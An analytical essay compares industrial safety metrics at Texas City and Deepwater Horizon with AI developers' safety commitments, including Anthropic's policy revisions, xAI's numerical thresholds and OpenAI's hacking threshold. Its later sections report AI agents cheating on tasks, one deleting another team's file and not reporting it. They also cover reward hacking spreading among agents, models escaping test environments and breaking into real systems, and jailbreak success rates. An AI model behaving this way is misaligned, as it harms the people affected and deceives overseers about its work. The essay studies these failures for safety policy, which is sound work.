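*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructs the events. Operators restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. When the tower overflowed, the rising pressure opened relief valves, which sent the liquid to a drum with a tall stack. The stack had no flare to burn off what came out, so the liquid shot from the top and formed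 a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

Engineers distinguish *personal safety*, which concerns falls, cuts and similar injuries, from *process safety*, which concerns keeping dangerous materials and energy under control. At Texas City, the process-safety figures worsened while the injury rate improved. Incidents in which a substance escaped from its equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large rise, though better reporting might explain part of it. The refinery completed 95% of its process-safety follow-up tasks in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the completion rate had fallen since the refinery dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. In 2003–04, the injury rate was the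 only safety measure in the bonus scheme.

The investigators had data on 19 startups of the tower in the five years before the explosion. Liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of them and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Even if all 19 ended without a disaster, the chance of one at the next startup could have been as high as about 15%.

Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety planners wrote that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's vice president for safety in refining later told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but did not because injury rates had improved. The injury rate didn't reflect the danger, and executives also treated its improvement as a reason not to act on other warnings.

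Twenty-three workers had died at Texas City in the previous 30 years. Three of them died in 2004, yet BP raised the site's bonuses that year. BP paid people based on the injury rate, although the deaths were a better warning.

At the board's request, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel credited BP with large improvements in personal injury rates but faulted it for neglecting process safety, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. The panel also cautioned that a company can go for years without a process safety accident and still be unsafe, and that a long period without one can make people complacent (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

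### Deepwater Horizon

In its *Sustainability Review 2009*, BP gave its goal as "no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment" and reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling quotes both statements in *Changing Business as Usual*. BP's goal covered explosions as well as sprained wrists, but a fall in injuries and spills couldn't show that explosions had become less likely.

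On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and its contractor Transocean visited the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. They came partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that caused lost working time, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012). The Macondo well beneath the rig blew out that day, and 11 people died.

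The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) includes a table of BP's safety figures for the Gulf in 2009. BP had recorded no deaths, and none of its own employees had missed a day's work through injury. The table had rows for overdue inspections, completed assessments of major accident risks and follow-up to those assessments, but BP had entered no numbers in them. It had no row for *well kicks*, in which oil or gas pushes unexpectedly into a well, sometimes before a blowout.

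Transocean's stated vision was "an incident-free workplace—all the time, everywhere". In September 2009 its president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that the company's supposed early-warning indicators "have nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". The bonus formula for that year still measured safety by injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects. After the blowout, Transocean gave itself a score of zero for recordable injuries, but its score for potential severity still allowed top managers to collect safety bonuses.

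The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists similar cases, including a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where seven workers died a few weeks after it won a national safety award based on injury records. But the board investigates plants that have had accidents, so award winners that never explode don't appear in its files. And if most refineries have low injury rates, most of those that explode will have low rates too. These cases therefore can't show that a low injury rate makes a disaster more likely, though they do show that managers were reassured by figures that had little to do with the main danger.

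### Why the danger doesn't appear in the count

Suppose the only fatal accident possible at a chemical plant is an explosion that would kill 15 people. The table shows the plant's prospects at three levels of risk.

| Chance of an explosion each year | Average deaths per year | Chance of ten years without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.75 | 60% |

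Suppose one plant is fifty times as dangerous as another, but each will probably get through a decade without a death. Managers at the safer plant could let its risk grow fiftyfold without seeing any change in the number of deaths.

If minor and major accidents have different causes, the injury rate won't show that an explosion is becoming more likely. New handrails will lower the rate, but a faulty gauge won't affect the rate until it causes an explosion. To learn whether that risk is rising, a company has to look for evidence about explosions specifically.

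### Near misses and other precursors

*Precursors* are events that could have become a disaster if something else had gone wrong, such as a leak that didn't ignite. They are useful because they are more common than disasters. The stack at Texas City had eight serious releases of flammable material in the years before the explosion. If each had a one in ten chance of igniting where people were working, the chance of getting through all eight unharmed would have been only 43%. Managers could have calculated this before the explosion.

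The calculation depends heavily on the one in ten, which is a guess. Reports of precursors also have to reach someone who will act on them. The refinery investigated only two of the eight releases as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any of BP's databases. In December 2009, a Transocean crew in the North Sea was slow to respond when oil and gas entered a well. The mixture reached the rig floor but didn't ignite, and the blowout preventer sealed the well. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not effectively passed them on to crews elsewhere. About a month before the Macondo blowout, the *Deepwater Horizon*'s own crew was slow to respond to a well kick. BP investigated and discussed the kick informally with Transocean, but nothing seems to have changed.

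Workers can also come to see a near miss as normal. A crew that has often seen the liquid rise past the top of the gauge without harm may conclude that this is how the tower starts up.

If managers reward workers for having fewer precursors, workers have a reason to hide them, as they do with injuries. Asking for more reports can cause a different problem. Transocean required everyone on the rig to hand in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Crew members told investigators that the quota led to pointless cards, which diluted the real concerns, and that people had lost their jobs over cards written by others. Most of the cards probably concerned things that are easy to see, such as missing safety glasses. In a survey a few weeks before the blowout, 46% of the crew said that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

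After the Texas City refinery explosion, the American Petroleum Institute drew up a standard set of process-safety indicators in response to the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, although the board's chairman wanted more emphasis on measures that can reveal trouble before an accident. Twenty years later, the board saw significant advances in chemical safety, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*.

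### Testing the safeguards

A company can show that disasters are rare with less evidence if it tests its safeguards separately. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 clean startups to show directly that fewer than one in 10,000 ends in disaster. But suppose a disaster can happen only if two safeguards fail together. With 300 clean tests of each, the company can show that each fails less than one time in 100. If their failures are independent, they will fail together less than one time in 10,000.

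Multiplying failure rates assumes that safeguards fail independently, but two emergency pumps in the same basement could fail together. At Texas City, the gauge and the high-level alarm failed during the same startup. If poor maintenance caused both failures, multiplying their separate failure rates would have made the tower look much safer than it was.

A test also needs a pass mark, and someone has to stop work when the result falls short. On the day of the blowout, the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* tested whether the cement was sealing the well, but had no written procedure or pass criteria for the test. According to the national commission, the cement mixture had repeatedly failed tests in the laboratory of its supplier, the contractor Halliburton. Halliburton's managers still let the job go ahead. At Texas City, workers ticked off critical startup steps that they had not completed.

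Hallowell's research group now promotes a method of this kind for construction. ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026) describes how safety staff identify the hazards with enough energy to do serious harm and assess whether effective controls are in place. A site has many such hazards on an ordinary day, so staff can learn from a visit even when nobody gets hurt.

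### Modelling the risk

Risk calculations, like those behind the limits for nuclear reactors, can cover events that have never happened, but only if the modellers think to include them. Reviewers at Texas City had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible. A 2004 assessment of major hazards on the *Deepwater Horizon* led to 27 recommendations, nearly all about personal safety and none about blowouts. The rig's hazard assessments also relied heavily on the crew acting correctly and promptly under the great strain of an emergency.

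Precursors and tests can expose some of these mistakes. A model that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million also contains assumptions about more common events, such as how often an alarm fails or a tower gets too full. At Texas City, anyone who checked the reviewers' judgement against the startup records would have seen that the liquid usually rose beyond the range of the gauge. That was a good reason to stop treating an overfilled tower as impossible, even though it didn't give the exact chance of an explosion.

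## What AI developers have promised and what became of it

The best-known promises by AI developers are mostly conditional commitments and pledges about conduct. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rules out a pledge of zero harm in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". In September 2023, Anthropic became the first developer to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its own products.

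Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists elements that include commitments to stop releasing or developing a model if a dangerous capability emerges before the protections against it are ready.

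These promises are only partly comparable to those about roads and refineries. Anyone could count the deaths in Los Angeles, but the developer usually judges whether its own model is dangerous and whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer can keep a promise to pause without doing anything if its models aren't yet dangerous. The oldest of these policies is also only three years old.

### Anthropic's promise to wait

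Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied the company's safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what its models could do. The company said it would pause if it couldn't put the next level in place before its models needed it. For example, if tests showed that a new model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need filters to block such help. It would also need to stop thieves from copying the model's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without the filters. If the filters took another three months, the model would have to wait until they were ready.

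The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels". This conditional commitment sets a limit on risk but doesn't express it as a number.

The promise had an exception, which Anthropic widened. Williams and Freund report that in the first version, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as if a reckless "bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe. Starting with the second version, in October 2024, it might do so if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

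The first exception was for an extreme scenario, but ordinary competition could trigger the second. If five rivals were close to a threshold and each independently had an 80% chance of installing equivalent safeguards, there would be a 67% chance that at least one wouldn't.

Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026 and has kept a public record of the changes. The record shows what happened to the main promise and several smaller ones.

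| Promise | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | One round in 2024 was three days late; Anthropic admitted this and extended the interval to six months | Missed |
| Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Withdrawn in March 2025 as needlessly complex | Abandoned |
| Protect weights against all but the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders | In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders | Probably redefined |
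| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Removed in February 2026 | Abandoned |
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | Launched by April 2026 | Kept |
| By January 2027, find jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them | Anthropic reported success in October 2026 | Kept |

Anthropic made the change on insiders in the same month that it first put its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, into effect. It justified the change by arguing, plausibly, that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. But Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, thought it would have been unrealistic, in the time available, to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Under the old wording, Anthropic might therefore have had to pause or admit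 that it had not met its commitment.

The two promises Anthropic kept both come from a newer list of goals, which it chose partly because it thought it could achieve them. One was to launch a project, which is not very demanding. The other was harder, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company judged its own success in both cases.

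### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

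Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which doesn't contain that threshold.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the exception applies | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at a future threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
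| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, never clearly defined | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Reporting on risk | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

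Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already allowed an exception based on rivals' behaviour, and that the new one changes the default from stopping to continuing when a safeguard is missing. Suppose Anthropic needs stronger security for its model weights and no rival has it. Under the old policy, it had to add that security or stop, unless it invoked the exception. Under the new one, it can continue without the security and explain its reasoning in a risk report. If that reasoning is partly that rivals are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

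Some promises to delay remain in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In two situations, the company will hold back a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own, in which case Anthropic will match them. Neither covers a close race with one careless rival. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of being careful, all five would be careful about 33% of the time.

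Even the meaning of "highly capable" has been hard to settle. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the rate of AI progress. To explain doubling, Anthropic supposes that developers normally use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

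In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this test compares progress with the past, not with what would have happened without AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed to a threefold gain and AI tools brought it back up to ninefold, the tools would have doubled the rate, but the threshold wouldn't count as crossed. Anthropic chose this comparison because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue. The comparison suits that purpose, but it also means that researchers could come to depend heavily on AI without triggering the stricter rules, as long as AI could not yet replace them all.

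The same update reduced the number of people guaranteed to see the full risk reports. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had promised them to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and a lightly edited version to the rest, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. An April update, however, gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

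### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well while its next requirement was achievable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make its models resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Its researchers developed classifiers, separate AI models that screen questions and answers for signs of weapons work. Other teams had to add the classifiers to products without making the products slow or expensive, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and make sure partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same classifiers.

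All of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that they did the work because the policy had made it a public goal of the whole company, and that Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak than they would otherwise have been. He isn't certain that the result was worth so much effort.

People at Anthropic generally understood the next demands to include protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought its models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then except to stop developing AI, possibly for years, or to restrict development so severely that the effect would be similar. The sense of urgency disappeared. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the thresholds were further away than they seemed.

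The people assessing the models also knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage Anthropic. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements, but he felt strong pressure to conclude that a model fell short of a threshold or that safeguards were on track. Chinese officials had a similar incentive when they counted deaths, because exceeding a ceiling could end their careers. There is statistical evidence of false figures in China, but the only evidence from Anthropic is Karnofsky's account of the pressure.

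He also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade others to join. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a period would have little evidence to show legislators and might seem to have raised a false alarm.

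Karnofsky's account of unreachable goals is persuasive, and it fits the history of road safety. Swedish officials said they missed the 2007 ceiling partly because whoever set it had not consulted the people who would have to meet it. His argument supports replacing an unreachable standard with a reachable one, but it doesn't show that missing the reachable standard should have no fixed consequence. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause if safeguards it knew how to build were not in place.

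Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews will be enough to make people take the new goals seriously. He compares the change to a runner who goes faster when chasing a personal best than when chasing a world record. That may be right for a company that wants to meet its safety goals, but the old promise was most useful when commercial interests made the company want to abandon those goals or pursue different ones.

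Risk assessments come under pressure because the company that decides whether its models are dangerous is also the one that would have to pause. Anthropic removed most of the requirement to pause but still makes most of the decisions about danger itself. Another possible remedy was to keep the requirement and give outsiders a larger role in those decisions.

### The people who relied on it

Some critics say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company when it mattered. Others say that people chose where to work partly because of it. For example, an engineer who worried about building dangerous AI might have joined Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. The company would have benefited from two years of her work, and she couldn't get that time back. On this view, a promise that a company can withdraw as soon as it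 becomes hard to keep only describes the company's current plans, and Anthropic should have presented its promise that way.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave too strong an impression, but says the company was always free to revise the policy and always warned that it might not hold if rivals did less. He has also seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

Anthropic put the warning in a footnote but called the policy "a public commitment" in the first sentence of the summary. Readers could reasonably give more weight to the first sentence. Williams and Freund likewise conclude that the company let people believe the promise was binding and failed to correct them.

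The promise to pause counts as *abandoned* rather than redefined, because Anthropic and Karnofsky were open about the change. Karnofsky called the move away from implied pauses the biggest change in the new version, whereas Volvo maintained that its deadline had never been a firm target. Anthropic also says it withdrew the promise before circumstances had tested it, so nobody can know whether the company would have kept it.

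Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which by its own reasoning would leave it unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models were adding. Or it could drop the promise, say why and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow.

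They still thought the loss was real. A company that releases a dangerous model after promising to pause faces a scandal, but one that releases the same model after publishing a report admitting the danger may face much less trouble. They also worried that other developers would copy the weaker promise without the reports. They suggested that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

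Their preference for the third option depends on their prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause even under the old policy, which led them to believe that little of practical value had been lost. Anthropic did pause nine months later.

### A pause without a promise

Accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed on 30 November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Johnson also quotes Amodei on two other delays. The company had stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and it had limited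 its employees' use of a model while it improved monitoring.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had promised to hold back a model if its classifiers weren't good enough. It later did so under a policy that didn't require it. An April update had only clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

This gives some support to Karnofsky, who had argued that a company could act responsibly without binding itself. It also weakens the argument that a company in a race can't afford to stop, at least for a few weeks, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But the delay was six weeks, while Karnofsky thought the old policy might require years, and investors might have reacted differently to a delay that long.

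Outsiders can't tell whether the pause was long enough. Amodei said Anthropic might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but the company has published no standard for that progress and will judge it itself. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be made safe, but he didn't say what evidence would change that belief.

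The reasons for the pause also expose a gap in the rewritten policy. Version 3.0 dropped the previous version's references to cyber operations, which had been under "active assessment" but never a formal risk category. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic no longer thought hacking likely to cause a catastrophe. That summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others got out of their test environments, and some broke into real systems. By November, unauthorised hacking was among Anthropic's reasons for holding a model back. The company could respond because it wasn't limited to the risks on its list, which is a point in favour of flexibility. But the list would have misled anyone who relied on it to learn which dangers would make Anthropic stop.

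Nolan reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, although Amodei has proposed an industry rule of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Weeks earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

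### xAI's two numbers

Some AI promises look more like the rate targets of airlines and factories. In August 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, set two numerical conditions for deploying its models (xAI, 2025). A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

For the first condition, xAI used its own set of harmless and restricted questions, developed with SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. For example, a tester might ask whether a drug has serious side effects, then ask again after telling the model to act as the manufacturer's press officer. If the answer changes from yes to no, the model has been dishonest. A wrong answer that stays the same in both conversations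 counts as an error rather than a lie.

Both of xAI's numbers were easier to check than "acceptable" risk, because a tester with the questions could measure either one quickly, without waiting for a disaster. By the rule of three, if a model answered none of 60 typical restricted questions, the tester could be about 95% confident that its answer rate was below 1 in 20. However, xAI did not promise to publish the results and said only that it might share them with "relevant audiences".

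A rate of 1 in 20 is also less strict than it sounds, because a person can ask repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95^n. That chance is slightly above 50% after 14 attempts and reaches 90% after 45.

The number of attempts matters a great deal, even though someone planning an attack would probably need answers to several questions, which makes the task harder. Suppose the person needs ten different answers and the model answers 5% of attempts. With 50 attempts at each question, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 45%. With five attempts at each, it is about one in three million. A company that closed accounts after a few restricted questions could therefore reduce the danger far more than one that cut its answer rate from 5% to 4%, but xAI's number would not reflect the difference.

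Real attempts are not independent, which could make the result better or worse. A model might answer the same 5% of questions every time and always refuse the rest, so asking again would gain nothing. Or someone might find a jailbreak that works on almost every question, making the average irrelevant. The rate also depends on which questions the company includes. A test full of blunt requests for weapons would be easy to pass, much as a factory can improve its defect rate by counting more opportunities for error.

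The limit on dishonesty is harder to defend. A model that lied in 49 out of 100 of these tests would pass. xAI also used the limit as its criterion for the risk of losing control of its models, but lying under pressure is at best indirect evidence of that risk. A model could be fairly honest with a pushy customer and still copy itself to another computer, just as a refinery can have few minor injuries while one of its towers is about to overflow. xAI acknowledged part of the problem when it warned that a model might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

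In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) kept both numbers and repeated that it planned to add more. Six months later, xAI (2026) published a new framework that omits both numbers and doesn't mention MASK. The company now assigns each risk to a tier, allows a margin of safety and decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't say what the tiers are.

Parts of xAI's new framework are an improvement. It covers manipulation as a separate risk and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI also takes hacking more seriously. In 2025 it had relied on its models' basic refusals because their hacking skills were below those of a human professional, but in 2026 it acknowledged that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help. The company also promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is close to the wording Anthropic had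 dropped four months earlier and has the same weakness.

Both numerical targets therefore count as *abandoned*. They were poor measures of the danger, and xAI could reasonably have replaced them with better ones, such as an answer rate against skilled attackers who can try many times. Instead, it replaced them with a judgement that nobody outside the company can check. Publishing the targets was still useful, because it let outsiders see when xAI dropped them.

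### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

Karnofsky feared that companies would avoid declaring a model dangerous if doing so would hurt them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did make such a declaration in 2026. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might meet that threshold. OpenAI had also recently had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

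Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the finding. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it had the right tools and access. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and it needed stronger safeguards as a result.

OpenAI's case shows that a developer can admit it has crossed its own highest threshold. The admission may have been easier because OpenAI believed it could build the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%, a substantial burden but a much smaller one than a pause of several years. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies respond best to demands they can meet.

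As the title of Constantin's article indicates, OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as a model was reaching its top threshold. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy when it found a threshold hard to rule out. The timing may be innocent, since people learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it, but that is also when a company has most to gain from a looser rule. To find out which happened, an outsider would have to compare the safeguards Astra had with those required by the framework in force when OpenAI first saw the evidence, and until someone does, the right label is *open*.

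### Two red lines

Anthropic has also made a conduct pledge about military and government use. An analysis from Fudan University describes two red lines that the company has maintained, which forbid using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and building it into fully autonomous weapons. Like Volvo's promise about people in its cars, the first red line protects only some of those who might be harmed, since it doesn't mention surveillance of anyone outside the United States.

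These lines are easier to understand than "acceptable risk", and Anthropic can refuse a contract that would cross them. It is harder to know whether a customer has secretly crossed them. In 2025 Claude became the first frontier model authorised for use on the US government's classified networks, where outsiders can't see how it is used and Anthropic may not see everything.

The Pentagon refused to accept the restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued over the designation. On the public record this pledge counts as *kept*. Unlike the promise to pause, it has held even when breaking it would have been much easier for Anthropic.

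## How an AI developer could word a safety commitment

Anthropic kept its two red lines but withdrew its promise to pause. One difference is that a company can keep a red line by refusing to sign a contract, whereas a promise to pause depends on whether a model's risk is "acceptable", which nobody can yet measure. A developer therefore needs more than one form of promise. For example, it can count how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) delete the wrong file, but it can only estimate the chance that someone will use its model to start an epidemic.

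| Kind of harm | Example | Suitable promise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent enough to count | An agent deletes files without permission | A rate target, with the total number published beside it |
| Too rare to count | A model helps someone build a biological weapon | A risk limit, which the developer uses to set danger thresholds and safeguards |
| The developer's own act | The company suppresses an evaluator's findings | A conduct pledge |

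### Failures that are common enough to count

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on AI models. It includes a cheating rate, the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

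A developer could promise that every new agent will score below 1% on this test before release. Gray Swan runs the same test on every developer's models and keeps the test items private, so developers can't train on them. An outsider could check the promise on release day.

The promise would still count a fudged test result the same as a colleague's lost work, and it might miss how agents behave in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A developer could therefore meet a limit for agents working alone and still sell teams of agents that cheat most of the time.

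Testers also miss some of the cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to read a model's reasoning and actions, and treats the rates of cheating it finds as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks, and a program can detect when an agent uses them. This avoids some of the uncertainty, but it doesn't measure how often agents find other loopholes.

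A developer that commits to a rate should also report the total number of failures. In Gray Swan's competition in November 2026, participants tried to get 26 models to break their rules and succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, or 157,308 times. About a quarter of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. A developer who wanted to look safe would quote only the 2.8%.

A total number of incidents is no better without a measure of exposure. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users reported, 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports. The site also doesn't give the number of tasks the agents performed, so a rise in reports could mean that agents were behaving worse or only that more people were using them.

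The total also depends on how thoroughly the developer searches. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked some, and that a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. If it had promised fewer than four such incidents, it would have seemed to keep the promise in July and would have had to admit breaking it in August. A commitment to a number of incidents should therefore also specify how the developer will search for them.

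Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars' injury crashes per mile with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, and reports far fewer. This helps a passenger choose between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi, whereas an agent's cheating rate of 0.8%, with no human rate beside it, doesn't help someone choose between the agent and a human assistant. But the human crash rate has to be estimated, because drivers don't report every crash. The count also omits harm done without a crash, such as when a taxi blocks a fire engine. Counting injuries still makes more sense than counting only deaths, because a fleet no safer than human drivers could cover many millions of miles without a death.

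Most AI developers can't copy Waymo yet, because nobody has counted how often human programmers delete each other's files.

### Catastrophes and risk limits

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that developers state how much risk is too much. For example, a developer could limit how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. They thought such limits were more principled than thresholds based on what a model can do, but much harder to assess reliably.

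Suppose a developer sets a limit of one in 1,000 per year on the chance that its model enables an attack that kills more than a thousand people. To check whether it meets this limit, the developer needs to know how many people would seriously attempt such an attack and how much the model would improve each one's chance of success. One expert might guess that one person a year will try, and that the model adds 0.01 percentage points to that person's chance. Another might guess that a hundred people a year will try, and that the model adds one percentage point to each person's chance. The first expert expects one extra attack every 10,000 years, and the second expects one every year. Neither guess is obviously unreasonable, so nobody can say whether the developer is within its limit.

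Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommended that for now developers use risk limits mainly to work out which abilities are dangerous, and base their decisions on those abilities. In the example, the developer might assume that ten people will try each year. The model may then add no more than 0.01 percentage points to each person's chance if the total is to stay within one in 1,000. The developer's biologists then have to judge which abilities would add more than that and test for them. One example might be the ability to find out why a beginner's experiment failed.

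That last step is still guesswork, because nobody can estimate these probabilities well. But the developer has written down that it assumed ten attackers, so an intelligence agency that knows of forty can correct that number, which it couldn't do if the developer had only called the risk "acceptable".

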